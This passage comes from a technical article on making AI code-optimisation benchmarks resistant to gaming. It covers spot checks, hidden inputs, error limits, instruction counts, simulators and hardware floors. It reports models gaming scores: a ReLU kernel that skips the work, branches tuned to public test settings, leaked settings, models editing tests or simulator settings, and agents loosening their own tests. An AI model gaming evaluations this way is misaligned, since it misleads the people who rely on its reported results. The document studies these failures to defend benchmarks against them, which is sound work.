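If the clock stops before the candidate's work has finished, the remaining work goes untimed. The candidate may also find the correct answer if it is ready too early. Some candidates need an untimed set-up stage, for example to compile code or reserve memory. They should not receive the timed input during that stage, or they could do the timed work there. *Omokage* has reviewers look for calculations moved into set-up or data transfer, and suggests timing the set-up stage separately when they suspect this.

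### How many runs to check

Verification can take longer than the kernel. Running it after the clock stops keeps it out of the score, but it still uses machine time and leaves data in the cache, which the harness has to clear before the next run. Checking a random sample of the timed runs takes less machine time. *MLPerf Inference Benchmark* describes a separate test that does this. A normal timed run does not record the system's answers because this would slow it down, so the test records a random selection and compares it with the answers from the accuracy run.

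Suppose a candidate skips a fraction $p$ of its runs, and the harness checks $k$ runs at random. If every skipped run would fail its check, the chance of catching at least one is:

$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

If a candidate skips the work in 10% of its runs, the harness needs 29 checks to have at least a 95% chance of catching it. With 28 checks the chance is 94.8%, and with 29 it is 95.3%.

| Share of runs skipped | Checks for a 95% chance | Checks for a 99% chance |
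|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 5% | 59 | 90 |
| 10% | 29 | 44 |
| 25% | 11 | 17 |
| 50% | 5 | 7 |

These figures assume a very large number of runs. If there are only 50 timed runs and five were skipped, checking 22 different runs is enough for a 95% chance of catching at least one skipped run.

A harness that reports the median time needs far fewer checks than one that reports the mean. A candidate that skips 10% of its runs can lower the mean by about 10%, an apparent speedup of 1.11×. This barely changes the median, which stays within the range of times of the runs it doesn't skip until it skips about half. Five checks have a 97% chance of catching a candidate that skips half its runs.

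The arithmetic also assumes that the candidate cannot detect which runs the harness will check. The safest way is to choose those runs after the candidate has returned its output, in a process it cannot read. Every run still needs a new input and an output filled with junk beforehand, because otherwise a skipped run can pass its check. The eigensolver would have passed any number of spot checks.

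For some tasks, the harness can check the whole output with much less computation than the task itself takes. To test whether $C$ is the product of two matrices $A$ and $B$, it can pick a random vector $r$ and compare $Cr$ with $A(Br)$. For matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, this takes about 100 million arithmetic operations, while recalculating the product takes about 137 billion. The check can miss a small error in a few entries because the comparison has to allow for rounding, but it would almost certainly catch a run that skipped the multiplication.

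New inputs also take up memory. In the eigensolver contest, one input for the largest workload takes about 0.67 GB, so 50 different inputs need about 34 GB. That fits in a B200's 192 GB of memory, but on a GPU without enough memory the harness would have to generate each input between timed runs. A designer can limit the total overhead by using spot checks while an agent is still revising its program, then checking every timed run of the final submission.

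## Testing on inputs and sizes the program was not tuned for

A program can do all its work during the timed run and still be fast because it is tuned to the test inputs. It may be correct only for positive numbers, or fast only at one matrix size. Hidden inputs can expose this if they differ from the public ones in the property the program relies on.

### Changing the values

KernelBench fills most of its test arrays with random numbers between 0 and 1. Zhang and colleagues built a hidden suite that runs each candidate on four versions of those arrays and rejects it if it fails on any of them.

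| Version | What it tends to expose |
|---|---|
| Original values | Ordinary mistakes |
| Multiplied by 3 | Overflow, and rounding errors that grow with the numbers |
| Multiplied by 0.01 | Division by numbers close to zero |
| Multiplied by −1 | Code that works only for positive numbers |

GPT-5.5's ReLU kernel shows why the last version matters. At the test's exact shape, the kernel returned its input unchanged. It reached a 374× speedup because the GPU neither read nor wrote the 1.6 billion numbers in the array. The test inputs are all positive and stay positive when multiplied by 3 or 0.01, so the kernel still passes. After negation, the correct output is all zeros, but the kernel returns numbers as low as −1. Testing other shapes would not have caught this, because the kernel computed ReLU correctly for them.

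Of the 29 tasks (11.6%) that only the hidden suite affected, 26 were single operations. That is not a rate of gaming, because some of the failures were honest numerical bugs. One GPT-5.5 kernel calculated a variance with this formula:

$$\mathrm{Var}(x) = \overline{x^2} - \bar{x}^{\,2}$$

Computing variance as the mean of the squares minus the square of the mean is fast because it needs only one pass over the data, but it can lose precision by subtracting two nearly equal numbers. For example, the variance of 1,000 and 1,000.1 is 0.0025. The two numbers being subtracted are near a million, where FP32 values are 0.0625 apart, so the subtraction cannot produce that answer. The kernel's error was below 0.0001 on the original inputs, 0.236 on the tripled inputs and 0.089 on the smallest inputs.

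Zhang and colleagues reviewed 453 kernels that passed the suite and beat the TF32 baseline, and judged four of them to be gaming. One calculated a hinge loss, which averages an error over a large table of predictions, but matched the labels to the table's rows instead of its columns. The predictions were independent random numbers, so the correct and incorrect versions gave nearly the same average, even when the predictions were scaled or negated. Predictions that are higher in the columns with positive labels would expose the mistake.

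Another of the four kernels calculated running products along rows of 32,768 numbers. Multiplying random numbers between 0 and 1 gives a result so small that FP32 rounds it to zero within about 150 steps. The kernel stopped there, left the rest of the row as zeros and ran 4.3× as fast as the baseline. Zero multiplied by any finite number is still zero, so the kernel's output is correct for other finite inputs too. But if the numbers were all close to 1, it would have to do all 32,768 multiplications and would lose its speed advantage. The suite cannot detect this, because it uses the hidden inputs only to check correctness and times the kernel on the original ones.

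The four multipliers are also fixed, so a model could learn to tune its code to them. A designer can draw new multipliers, signs and patterns after each submission.

Hidden tests may add less on ordinary programming problems. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark in which agents can easily hard-code the test cases or edit the test files, reports that a model judge detected clear cases of gaming well and that hidden tests improved detection very little. A timing benchmark still needs hidden tests to reject kernels with unintentional bugs, such as the variance formula.

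### Changing sizes and settings

*Gaming Without an Attacker* (Gallego, 2026) measured how often a speedup disappears at a setting the model never tested, using 22 scientific and cryptographic tasks on an Apple M1 Pro chip. Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 each revised a starting kernel over 10 to 15 rounds, with prompts that did not encourage gaming. In every round, the harness reported the kernel's speed and correctness on a few public settings and kept the new version only if it scored higher. After the last round, the harness ran the winning kernel on one hidden setting, such as a new size or a different distribution of data.

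The models produced 53 wins, meaning kernels at least 1.05× as fast as the starting kernel on the public settings. At the hidden setting, 16 of the 53 (30%) gave a wrong answer or fell short of 1.05×. Gallego describes four ways a win can mislead:

| Type | Example | Public speedup | Hidden speedup | Number among the 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned branch: fast code for the public settings, slow code for others | Opus 4.7, a step in a cryptographic proof | 8.14× | 0.90× | 9 |
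| Broken branch: faulty code that no public setting runs | Gemini 3.1 Pro, another proof step | 36.5× | Wrong answer | 2 |
| Overfitted strategy: a method that suits the public data or sizes | Gemini 3.1 Pro, sorting values into buckets | 6.87× | 1.02× | 3 |
| Leaked setting: special code for a hidden setting named in the task | Gemini 3.1 Pro, a hash function | 10.4× | 15.7× | 0, because these kernels pass |

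The other two failures were harmless. At the hidden setting, the starting kernel already ran close to the hardware's limit, so even a better kernel could not run much faster.

All nine kernels with tuned branches gave correct answers at the hidden setting, but eight were slower than the kernel they started from. A harness that checked only correctness at that setting would have caught two of the 16 failures. Gallego therefore advises designers to also require speed at the hidden setting, which means timing the baseline there too.

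Reading the code is a weaker safeguard. Opus 4.7 sped up one kernel with small lookup tables. The code had no suspicious branch, and the model's reasoning never mentioned the hidden setting. At the public setting, each GPU thread ran three copies of the new routine, but the hidden setting needed 15, which overflowed the thread's fastest memory and cut the speed to 0.34×. Written rules did not help much either. The rules for the proof task in the table's first row forbade hardcoding settings. The winning kernel complied by reading the setting at run time, but it then switched to special code if the setting had the public value.

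Three task descriptions had leaked details by accident, and Gallego had all three models attempt those tasks again with and without the leaked details. Four kernels had special code that depended on a leak, and none did once the details were removed. The number of kernels that passed at the hidden setting barely changed, from seven of nine to eight of nine. The leak mattered most where the hidden setting required different arithmetic. On one encryption task, GPT-5.5's speedup at the hidden setting fell from 2.31× to 0.68× when the leaked details were removed.

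Hiding the test setting does not prevent gaming if the setting comes from a short public list, such as the number sizes in an encryption standard, because a model can write a branch for every entry. If the harness picks one of $M$ equally likely settings and the candidate has special code for $L$ of them, the chance that it has code for the hidden one is $L/M$. With ten branches and 100,000 possible sizes, that chance is one in 10,000. Models also tend to guess round numbers. For example, GPT-5.5 tuned kernels for powers of two, and hidden sizes of 192 and 1,536 exposed them.

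The harness should vary the distribution of the data as well as the input size. Testing a large range of sizes does not stop every failure, because one branch can cover thousands of sizes, and a program's strategy can be overfitted without any branch on size.

The 30% figure comes from one chip and one search for each model and task. When Gallego repeated three of Opus 4.7's searches, one of the original wins did not recur. The result is good evidence that these failures occur without any instruction to cheat, but the 30% figure is only a rough estimate of how often they do.

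### Public gains without private gains

*Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, a 2026 workshop paper, compares agents' scores on public and private tests. The public score rose but the private score did not in 73.8% of KernelBench optimisations and 46.8% of those on ALE-Bench, a set of algorithm problems. Longer searches seem to make this more common. The rate grew from 26.4% after 10 optimisation steps to 57.8% after 100. Asking the agent to criticise its own work lowered the KernelBench rate by 17 to 19 points in some cases but had no consistent effect on ALE-Bench.

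The paper counts all of these cases as reward hacking. Its definition, like SpecBench's, includes unintentional overfitting, and it may include lucky timings, which also become more likely over 100 steps. So the figures are better for judging how far to distrust a public score than for estimating how often agents cheat.

Gallego derives a limit on how misleading a public score can be. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1, the harness uses $N$ randomly drawn test settings, and the agent receives $k$ bits of feedback. With probability $1-\beta$, the true score is no more than $r$ below the public one:

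$$r = \sqrt{\frac{(k+1)\ln 2 + \ln(1/\beta)}{2N}}$$

If the harness answers only "better" or "not better", each answer gives the agent one bit. After ten such answers, guaranteeing an error of at most 0.1 with 95% confidence takes about 530 settings. If the harness instead reports exact speeds on three settings each round, the same guarantee takes about 67,000. Gallego's tasks had three settings. The formula covers the worst case, so the actual inflation may be much smaller, but few designers could run enough public tests to rule it out. It is easier to keep a private set, run it once after the search ends, and give the agent no feedback from it.

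### Setting the error limit

A candidate can also gain speed by calculating less accurately. KernelBench accepts an output $y$ if it is close enough to the reference's output $r$:

$$|y - r| \le a + b\,|r|$$

Here $a$ is the absolute limit and $b$ is the relative limit. The current version of KernelBench sets both to 0.0001 for FP32. In *The Next Frontier for AI-Generated Kernels*, Martínez and Sorensen (2026) examined five matrix multiplication kernels written in Triton, a GPU programming language that uses TF32 by default. Each needed a limit between 0.0007 and 0.001 to pass, so all five would fail KernelBench's check but pass the limit of 0.001 that Zhang and colleagues used. When Martínez and Sorensen switched the kernels to full FP32, which is much slower, all five passed at 0.0001. On a task meant to require FP32, the looser limit would let a candidate gain speed by using TF32.

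The same error limit can be too loose for one task and too strict for another. In KernelBench's softmax task, each row has 393,216 outputs that add up to 1, and none can exceed about 0.000007, so an output of all zeros always passes. But a textbook matrix multiplication failed a task that adds up about a million products for each output, because it added them in a different order from PyTorch. With inputs between 0 and 1, the correct answers are around 262,000, so the largest difference, 53.5, is an error of about 0.02%, roughly twice the limit. Adding the products more carefully cut the difference to about 0.03.

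Tightening the limit can raise a model's score. When Zhang and colleagues tightened theirs from 0.001 to 0.0001, GPT-5.5's share of correct single operations fell from 99% to 83%, but its average speedup rose from 0.90× to 1.25× because the stricter check removed many of its slow kernels. Counting each failure as 1× would only lower the average to about 1.20×, so the designer should compare speeds under two limits only on tasks that pass both.

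A better approach is to measure how much error correct programs make:

1. Run several correct kernels, all at the precision the task allows, on many different inputs.
2. Compare their outputs with a reference calculated in double precision, which keeps about 16 digits.
3. Record the largest error in each run, and find the value that 95% of runs stay below.
4. Multiply that value by a safety factor, such as 1.5.
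5. Test the limit on other honest kernels and on kernels with deliberate faults.

Sarkar (2026), in *Operator-Aware Mixed-Precision Tolerance Calibration for Tensor Kernels*, set limits this way for each operation and number format. The measured limits caught 82.4% of 2,467 test cases run on faulty kernels, compared with 73.2% for hand-chosen limits. They also rejected 20 of 1,882 correct cases, while the hand-chosen limits rejected none. For one FP16 kernel, the measured limit was 2,184 times as strict as the hand-chosen one. Sarkar used one type of GPU and counted false alarms on the same correct kernels used to set the limits, so new kernels might trigger more false alarms.

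Even a measured error limit may suit some inputs badly. *Beyond atol and rtol* (Shi, 2026) tested correct versions of a kernel that rescales each row of a matrix. They needed a limit of 0.00625 on ordinary random data but 0.125, 20 times as much, on rows close to zero. Shi's tool calculates a separate limit for each output from the inputs and the precision allowed at each step. It caught 116 of 124 deliberately faulty kernels, while four fixed limits caught between 59 and 83. It raised no false alarms in 33,960 runs of correct kernels on each of two GPUs. To use the tool, someone has to write a reference that states where every step may round.

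Shi also searched the histories of 11 kernel libraries and estimated that developers loosened limits about 2.5 times as often as they tightened them. Loosening a limit in a benchmark can raise scores, so the benchmark needs a new version number when this happens, just as it does when the baseline changes.

### What accepted errors do inside a model

In *Understanding the Impact of Tolerance Threshold in Automated GPU Kernel Optimization* (November 2026), Wang, Ni and colleagues tested whether kernels that pass KernelBench's limits are safe to use. They put 1,160 published kernels into 13 AI models, replacing one operation at a time, and ran 2,739 comparisons. At least one of the model's answers changed in 55% of them. Accuracy stayed within half a percentage point in 94.7% of comparisons, but it fell by more than 50 points in 11. In the worst case, Gemma-4-E4B, a small Google language model,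 fell from 67.0% to 5.5% accuracy on multiple-choice exam questions.

The team also added random errors of a chosen size to correct outputs. In the larger Gemma-4-12B, errors of up to 0.01 changed 73.6% of answers when added after one operation and none when added after the model's final layer. Wang and colleagues conclude that their results do not establish a single error limit that is safe everywhere.

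Loose limits probably do not explain the worst failures. Real replacement kernels for that same final layer caused some of the largest drops in both Gemma models, although small random errors there had not affected the larger one. In one test of the smaller model, two kernels produced infinite or undefined scores on 840 of 1,000 questions, while a third caused no change. Those two kernels probably fail on sizes or values that KernelBench did not test. If so, a stricter limit on the old inputs would not have caught them, but testing on inputs recorded from a real model might have.

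### Proving a kernel correct

A mathematical proof can cover every input. Martínez and Sorensen had AI agents solve all 100 of KernelBench's single-operation tasks in Kuiper, a language in which a computer checks the program against a mathematical description of its task. A proof that a ReLU kernel is correct has to hold for negative numbers, so GPT-5.5's shortcut could not pass. Neither could a kernel that fails only on a secret value, which random tests would almost never find.

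The guarantees vary between tasks. For simple operations such as ReLU, the proof establishes the exact floating-point output. Martínez and Sorensen count 14 exact proofs in their main text but mark 22 in their appendix. The other proofs show that a kernel uses the right formula but do not limit its rounding error. A kernel that calculates in lower precision could satisfy such a proof, so the harness still needs an error limit.

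The proofs also rely on a few unproven technical assumptions about memory access, and they don't cover the short pieces of code that connect the kernels to PyTorch. People still had to review the work, because the agents sometimes called the PyTorch reference instead of their own kernel, or wrote their own tests with looser limits.

A proof of correctness does not show how fast a kernel runs. The running-product kernel and the kernels with tuned branches are all correct for finite numbers, so they would still need timing on hidden inputs. The Kuiper kernels are not yet competitive with hand-tuned code, so for now proof is more useful as an extra check on important kernels than as an entry requirement.

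### When specialisation is legitimate

Programmers often tune a kernel for one fixed size. Zhang and colleagues describe a GPT-5.5 kernel with a loop that always runs 64 times, once for each channel. Because that number is fixed, the compiler can write out all 64 steps and keep the intermediate values in the GPU's fastest memory. The kernel ran 2.2× as fast as the baseline. A version that accepted any number of channels would lose much of that gain. Zhang and colleagues therefore change the values in their hidden tests but never the shapes, arguing that testing other shapes would measure how adaptable a kernel is instead of how well the model optimised it.

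Martínez and Sorensen disagree and want every kernel tested at several sizes. A kernel in a general-purpose library has to handle whatever size the user supplies. The 64-step kernel would silently skip any channels after the 64th and return a wrong answer.

Both positions make sense, but for different users. A company that runs one model millions of times a day knows its matrix sizes and has good reason to tune for them. Gallego's task descriptions, however, required code that works across settings, so a kernel that slows down at a new setting does not meet that requirement.

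Some cases are hard to classify because the task is ambiguous. In one KernelBench task, the reference program uses vectors of length 512 by default, but the test sets the length to 128. GPT-5.5 wrote a kernel that works only up to 128. Two model judges classified it as a hack, but Zhang and colleagues overruled them. Another hard case is the *Accelerate Bench* submission whose speedup fell from 63.36× to 19.73× on new values and different computing resources. It was still much faster than the original program, but the first figure would mislead anyone whose data differed from the test's.

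The task statement should settle such questions before anyone writes a candidate, by saying which inputs count:

| What the task promises | What the candidate may do | What the hidden tests should change |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed shape, any finite values | Build the shape into the code | The values, at the same shape |
| Any shape within a stated range | Use different methods for different sizes | The shape and the values, with speed measured at each shape |
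| Data from a stated source | Exploit patterns typical of that source | The sample, drawn again from the same source |

The statement should also give the permitted precision and error, and explain how the score combines results from different sizes. The hidden tests can then stay within the stated range, so they do not penalise legitimate specialisation. The designer can require the program to stop with an error message on inputs outside the range, so a user who later runs the 64-channel kernel on 128 channels immediately learns that it does not support that size.

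## Counting work instead of measuring time

A program that passes every hidden test can still have a misleading time, because the time depends on the machine and the clock as well as the program. Designers can reduce this uncertainty by counting the work a program does instead of timing it.

| Measure | How to get it | What it catches that a clock may miss | What it ignores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executed instructions | Read a counter built into the processor | Small changes hidden by timing noise | Cache misses, waiting and the benefit of parallel work |
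| Simulated cycles | Run the program on a software model of a processor | Small changes, including in memory use if the model has caches | Anything the model leaves out |
| Operations and bytes moved | Calculate the minimum for the task, then read the actual amount from a profiler | Skipped work | How efficiently the hardware does the work |
| Growth with input size | Measure time or instructions at several sizes | Saved answers, and code tuned to one size | Any improvement that is the same at every size |

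These measures depend on the machine much less than time does, but a different compiler or type of processor can still change a count.

### Instruction counts

Most processors can count the instructions they complete, and on Linux a standard tool called perf reads the counter. *COFFE* (Peng, Wan and colleagues, 2025) uses these counts to score programs on 756 programming problems. It compares each program's count with that of a known solution on the same machine, because raw counts differ between machines.

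To test how repeatable the counts were, they ran correct solutions 12 times each and dropped the highest and lowest measurements. The spread was 2.37% to 5.65% for running times, depending on the set of problems, and 0.003% to 0.005% for instruction counts. With five runs of each program, a benchmark can detect a speedup of about 1.09× if the spread is 5%, and a difference of about 0.01% if the spread is 0.005%.

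Instruction counts are not perfectly repeatable. *Non-Determinism and Overcount on Modern Hardware Performance Counter Implementations* (Weaver, Terpstra and Moore, 2021) found that Intel and AMD processors usually count an extra instruction whenever the hardware interrupts the program. If the hardware interrupts a program 1,000 times while it executes a billion instructions, the error is one in a million, which is too small to affect a benchmark. The count can vary much more for a program that uses random numbers or the time of day, because it may take a different path on each run.

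Repeatable counts are also useful for training. *Towards Better Correctness and Efficiency in Code Generation* (2025) describes a method that rewards a model when its program uses fewer instructions than other programs written for the same task. The method takes the logarithm of each count because raw counts vary so widely that they can make training unstable.

### Why fewer instructions can take longer

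Peng and colleagues base their method on a standard formula:

$$\text{processor time} = \text{instructions} \times \text{cycles per instruction} \times \text{time per cycle}$$

They treat the last two terms as properties of the machine and find correlations of 0.96 to 1.00 between instruction counts and time. But cycles per instruction also depends on the program. A high correlation across many different programs does not guarantee that instruction counts will correctly rank two similar ones by speed.

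Suppose a program executes 1,000 million instructions at 0.9 cycles each and misses the cache 0.5 million times, with each miss adding 200 cycles. It takes 900 + 100 = 1,000 million cycles. A candidate replaces an orderly pass through an array with lookups scattered across memory. It executes 700 million instructions but misses the cache 4 million times, so it takes 630 + 800 = 1,430 million cycles. The candidate executes 30% fewer instructions but takes 43% longer.

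Parallel code can have the opposite result. Suppose a program executes 6,000 million instructions on one core, at one cycle each. A parallel version spreads the work evenly over eight cores but needs 20% more instructions to divide the work and combine the results. The table gives the times for both examples on a 3 GHz processor.

| Program | Instructions | Cores | Time | Speedup by instruction count | Speedup by time |
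|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orderly memory access | 1,000 million | 1 | 0.33 s | 1× | 1× |
| Scattered memory access | 700 million | 1 | 0.48 s | 1.43× | 0.70× |
| One core | 6,000 million | 1 | 2.0 s | 1× | 1× |
| Eight cores | 7,200 million | 8 | 0.3 s | 0.83× | 6.67× |

The parallel program finishes much sooner, but it uses 2.4 seconds of processor time instead of 2.0. The instruction count is therefore the better guide for someone who pays for processor time, and elapsed time is better for someone waiting for the answer.

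Instruction counts can also be gamed. A division counts the same as an addition, although it usually takes longer. Work that a candidate offloads to another process or the GPU may not appear in the count.

### PIE's simulated processor

A simulator can account for cache misses, which an instruction count leaves out. Shypula, Madaan and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Performance-Improving Code Edits*, used one to build PIE, a dataset of more than 77,000 pairs of slower and faster C++ programs. They ran the programs in gem5, a detailed processor simulator, configured to imitate an Intel Skylake chip. A deterministic program gets the same simulated time on every run.

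"Learning Performance-Improving Code Edits" adopted a simulator after timing 500 pairs of identical programs on real hardware. On average, the second program in each pair appeared to run 1.12× as fast as the first, and the top 5% of pairs showed a speedup of 1.91×. A simulator also keeps the scoring clock out of the candidate program's reach, since the program runs inside the simulated machine and the clock is outside it.

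The main drawback of detailed simulation is that it is far slower than running a program normally. The PIE team ran 42.8 million simulations and left out tests that took more than two minutes. Long tests are often the best at revealing a better algorithm, so this limit may remove some of the most useful ones.

Simulation doesn't prevent overfitting either. Shypula and colleagues reviewed 120 of their best model's optimised programs and found that 10 had gained speed by making arrays smaller. Some of those arrays might be too small for inputs outside the tests.

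Careful timing can sometimes make a simulator unnecessary. In *FasterPy*, Wu, Han and colleagues (2025) studied PIE's Python tasks, which have no simulated times. They ran an earlier timing program three times on 752 solutions and compared the resulting speed rankings. The agreement between rankings was −0.05, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no better than chance. Their own version, which excludes process startup time, scored 0.98. However, it runs the clock in the same process as the code, so a solution written to cheat could interfere with the timing.

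### Anthropic's simulated chip

Anthropic's performance-engineering exercise uses a much simpler simulator. The task is to write a fast program for an imaginary chip, and the score is the number of clock cycles the program takes. Hume's *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations* describes how Anthropic used the exercise to test job applicants, then published it after Claude Opus 4.5 matched the best human result within the two-hour limit.

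In each cycle, a core carries out one bundle of instructions, which may contain several operations for different parts of the core. Mintlify's *Machine Class Overview*, a guide to the simulator's code, shows that every operation finishes within its cycle, so reading from memory takes the same time wherever the data is. The score is therefore exactly repeatable, but the exercise cannot test how well a program uses a cache. The starting program takes 147,734 cycles, and Opus 4.5's best published result is 1,363, a speedup of 108×.

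The simulator can run several cores, but the published version sets the number to one. Cores run in parallel, and a step by all of them counts as one cycle, so adding cores can lower the score without improving the program. Hume had removed multicore work from the exercise because Claude had already solved that part and the work revealed little about the applicants.

Anthropic (2026) warns in the exercise's instructions that none of the first-day solutions below 1,300 cycles were valid. In every case, a language model had changed the tests to make the problem easier. The instructions give the example of a model that writes a program for several cores, gets no speedup, and "fixes" the setting that limits it to one core. The resulting speedup is false even if the change was meant to correct a mistake.

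A candidate may be able to add cores to a simulated processor by editing a number, which it cannot do on a real one. It could also try to change how many operations fit in a bundle, or the cycle counter itself. The simulator's code and settings therefore need the same protection as a timer.

Anthropic keeps a frozen copy of the simulator with the tests and asks entrants to run a command that shows whether those files have changed. This catches accidental edits but relies on entrants to report the result honestly. *About the Anthropic Take-Home Challenge* describes a stronger defence, used by the investment firm Paradigm on its public leaderboard for the exercise. Paradigm runs the submitted code only to produce a list of instructions. Trusted code then checks the list and simulates it on nine new random inputs, so entrants gain nothing by editing their own copy of the simulator. The highest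 cycle count becomes the score.

Paradigm lists a result of 999 cycles for Claude Fable 5. A score below 1,300 was good reason for suspicion when the exercise came out, but a newer model can now score that low legitimately.

### Growth tests

A growth test measures a program at input sizes n, 2n and 4n and compares the results. A linear method does twice the work when the input doubles, and a quadratic method does four times the work. For a method whose work grows in proportion to n log n, such as a good general sorting method, the ratio is slightly above two:

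$$\frac{2n\log_2(2n)}{n\log_2 n} = 2\left(1+\frac{1}{\log_2 n}\right)$$

These are the expected ratios when n is 16,384:

| Method | Cost at 2n divided by cost at n | Cost at 4n divided by cost at 2n |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| n log n | 2.14 | 2.13 |
| Quadratic | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| Returns a saved answer | About 1 | About 1 |

Suppose a program that sorts its inputs takes 1.00, 2.14 and 4.57 milliseconds at the three sizes. A candidate that returns saved answers for those inputs might take 0.02 milliseconds each time. If the harness then supplies new values at the same sizes, the candidate has to sort them, and its times rise to about those of the first program. The eigensolver in the GPU MODE contest, which recognised each matrix from 256 values regardless of the matrix's size, would probably have shown the same pattern.

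A candidate can produce a flat result without having saved its answers. One of PIE's examples adds up the whole numbers from 1 to N. The slower program uses a loop, while the faster one calculates N(N + 1)/2 directly, so the amount of work it does barely changes with N. A flat result is suspicious when the answer depends on every item in the input, because a program that computes the answer has to read them all.

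Growth tests can also expose code tuned to one input size. If a candidate is very fast at size n but takes 16 times as long at size 2n, it may have a special branch for n.

The inputs have to be large enough to show how the number of steps grows, and the arrangement of the data matters too. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesizing Performance Constraints for Evaluating and Improving Code Efficiency*, give the example of quicksort, a common sorting method that usually takes n log n steps on a randomly ordered list of n items but can take n² on one in reverse order. The designer should therefore repeat the test on several kinds of input.

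Instruction counts are often better than times for this test. The ratios for linear and n log n methods differ by only about 7%, which timing noise can hide. Even a linear method's time can rise sharply when the data becomes too large for the cache. If the instruction count grows linearly but the time grows faster, the cause is probably a memory problem.

### Using counts to check a time

If a candidate is 10× as fast as the baseline, some other measurement should usually differ too. The designer can compare how many instructions the two programs executed, how many bytes they moved to and from memory, and how many cores they used.

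| What changed along with the 10× speedup | Likely explanation | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| Far fewer instructions | A better algorithm, or skipped work | Test new inputs and growth |
| Similar instructions, far fewer bytes | Better use of the cache | Compare cache misses |
| Similar or more instructions, more cores | Parallel work | Confirm that the task allows the extra cores |
| None of these | A false time, a slowed baseline, or less waiting | Time both programs again in separate processes |

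When none of the three has changed, the speedup needs an explanation. It may be legitimate, for example because the baseline spent most of its time waiting for a disk or used slower instructions than the candidate. But gaming can produce the same pattern. The *CUDA-L1* programs that moved work to untimed queues still did the work, so counts covering the whole run would have stayed about the same while the measured time fell.

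Byte counts can expose skipped work directly. KernelBench's ReLU task uses 1.6 billion four-byte numbers, so a correct kernel has to read 6.4 GB and write another 6.4 GB. A profiler would have recorded almost no memory traffic for GPT-5.5's fake kernel. A low count can also be legitimate, as when the faster program for KernelBench's diagonal matrix avoided multiplying by zeros.

A stored instruction count is also a sensitive check on the baseline. An unchanged baseline's running time may drift by several percent, but its instruction count should barely change, so even a 1% difference is worth investigating. This check would reveal an attack that made the baseline execute extra instructions, but it could miss one that only made the baseline wait.

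Counts of cache misses and memory traffic need wider limits. *HPCCFA* (2026) notes that cache hits and misses can differ between runs of the same code. The designer can run the baseline several times to find the normal range of each count.

### Getting counts from GPUs and cloud machines

GPU profilers, such as NVIDIA's Nsight Compute, can report how many instructions a kernel executed, how many bytes it moved and how much of the chip it used. A profiler may have to run a kernel several times to collect all these measurements, so the official time should come from a separate run without the profiler. Both runs should use the same kind of input, and the candidate code should not be able to detect which one is being profiled.

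NVIDIA has by default restricted its GPU performance counters to administrators since a 2018 security notice about programs that could use them to spy on other users of the same GPU. Using a profiler inside a container therefore requires either enabling access on the host machine or giving the container administrator powers. Enabling access on the host is safer for a benchmark, because a candidate running in a container with administrator powers might also get those powers.

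People who rent a GPU often cannot change the host's settings, so msaroufim, in *Enable NVIDIA Nsight Compute Profiling for Your Customers*, asks cloud companies to enable profiling for them. Access to counters on ordinary processors can also be limited. *Engineering Record And Replay For Deployability*, a 2017 report, found that most cloud providers did not offer these counters on their virtual machines, partly because they could leak information between customers. That may have changed, so a designer should check before building a benchmark around them.

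Other software can also disturb the counters. *Lightweight User-Space Record And Replay* (2016) describes a feature of VMware's virtual machine software that made the count of one type of instruction vary between runs until users turned it off. According to an error message quoted in *Ncu not running on WSL2 Ubuntu*, GPU profiling may fail if a monitoring tool is collecting data at the same time.

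### Choosing between counts and time

Instruction counts suit questions about algorithms, such as whether a new version of a single-threaded program does less work. They are especially useful on a shared machine, or when the expected improvement is too small to time reliably. Simulated cycles suit a designer who needs exact repeatability, or who wants to test code for a chip that isn't available.

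Time should remain the official score when a benchmark is meant to show whether users will get their results sooner. This is true of most GPU benchmarks, where speedups often come from better memory use or from running more work in parallel. A count can even rise when a program gets faster in these ways. In those benchmarks, counts are most useful for deciding which fast times to investigate.

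## Calculating the fastest time the hardware allows

Counts of operations and bytes can also show that a reported time is impossible. A GPU has a peak rate of calculation and a peak rate of moving data to and from its main memory, and no kernel can exceed either. The chip can calculate and move data at once, so the shortest possible time for a task is the larger of the two times:

$$T_{\text{floor}} = \max\left(\frac{\text{operations}}{\text{peak compute rate}},\ \frac{\text{bytes moved}}{\text{peak memory bandwidth}}\right)$$

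This is the hardware floor. Engineers know the formula as the roofline model, and NVIDIA calls the result the speed-of-light (SOL) time.

The Scaling Intelligence Lab works through an example in its notes on KernelBench v0.1. The task is to multiply two BF16 matrices, each with 4,096 rows and columns, on an NVIDIA H100 SXM5. Each of the 16.8 million outputs takes 4,096 multiplications and about as many additions, which makes 137 billion operations in total. The kernel has to read two matrices and write a third, at two bytes per number, so it moves 101 MB. The chip's peaks are 990 trillion BF16 operations and 3.35 TB per second:

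$$\frac{137.4\times10^{9}}{990\times10^{12}} = 0.139\text{ ms} \qquad\qquad \frac{100.7\times10^{6}}{3.35\times10^{12}} = 0.030\text{ ms}$$

The floor is therefore 0.139 milliseconds. A candidate with a reported time of 0.05 milliseconds cannot have done the full calculation in that time, because it would have needed to run at nearly 2.8 times the chip's peak rate. The floor also limits the speedup over a 0.2-millisecond baseline to 0.2/0.139, or 1.44×, so a reported speedup of 2× is not credible.

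The hardware figures have to match the exact chip. KernelBench's ReLU task moves 12.8 GB, which takes at least 3.8 milliseconds on the SXM5 version of the H100 but about 6.4 on the PCIe version, whose memory is slower. The lab reports a running time of 6.97 milliseconds on "an H100", so the largest possible speedup could be 1.8× or only 1.1×, depending on the version. Data sheets also often list a higher compute rate that applies only to matrices with a regular pattern of zeros.

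The compute rate is proportional to the clock speed, so if the harness locks the processor at three-quarters of its normal speed, the matrix floor rises to 0.185 milliseconds. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (Hari, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) describes NVIDIA agents that use floors to decide what to optimise. These floors use published peaks scaled to the clock speed that the GPU reports.

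### How SOLAR calculates floors from code

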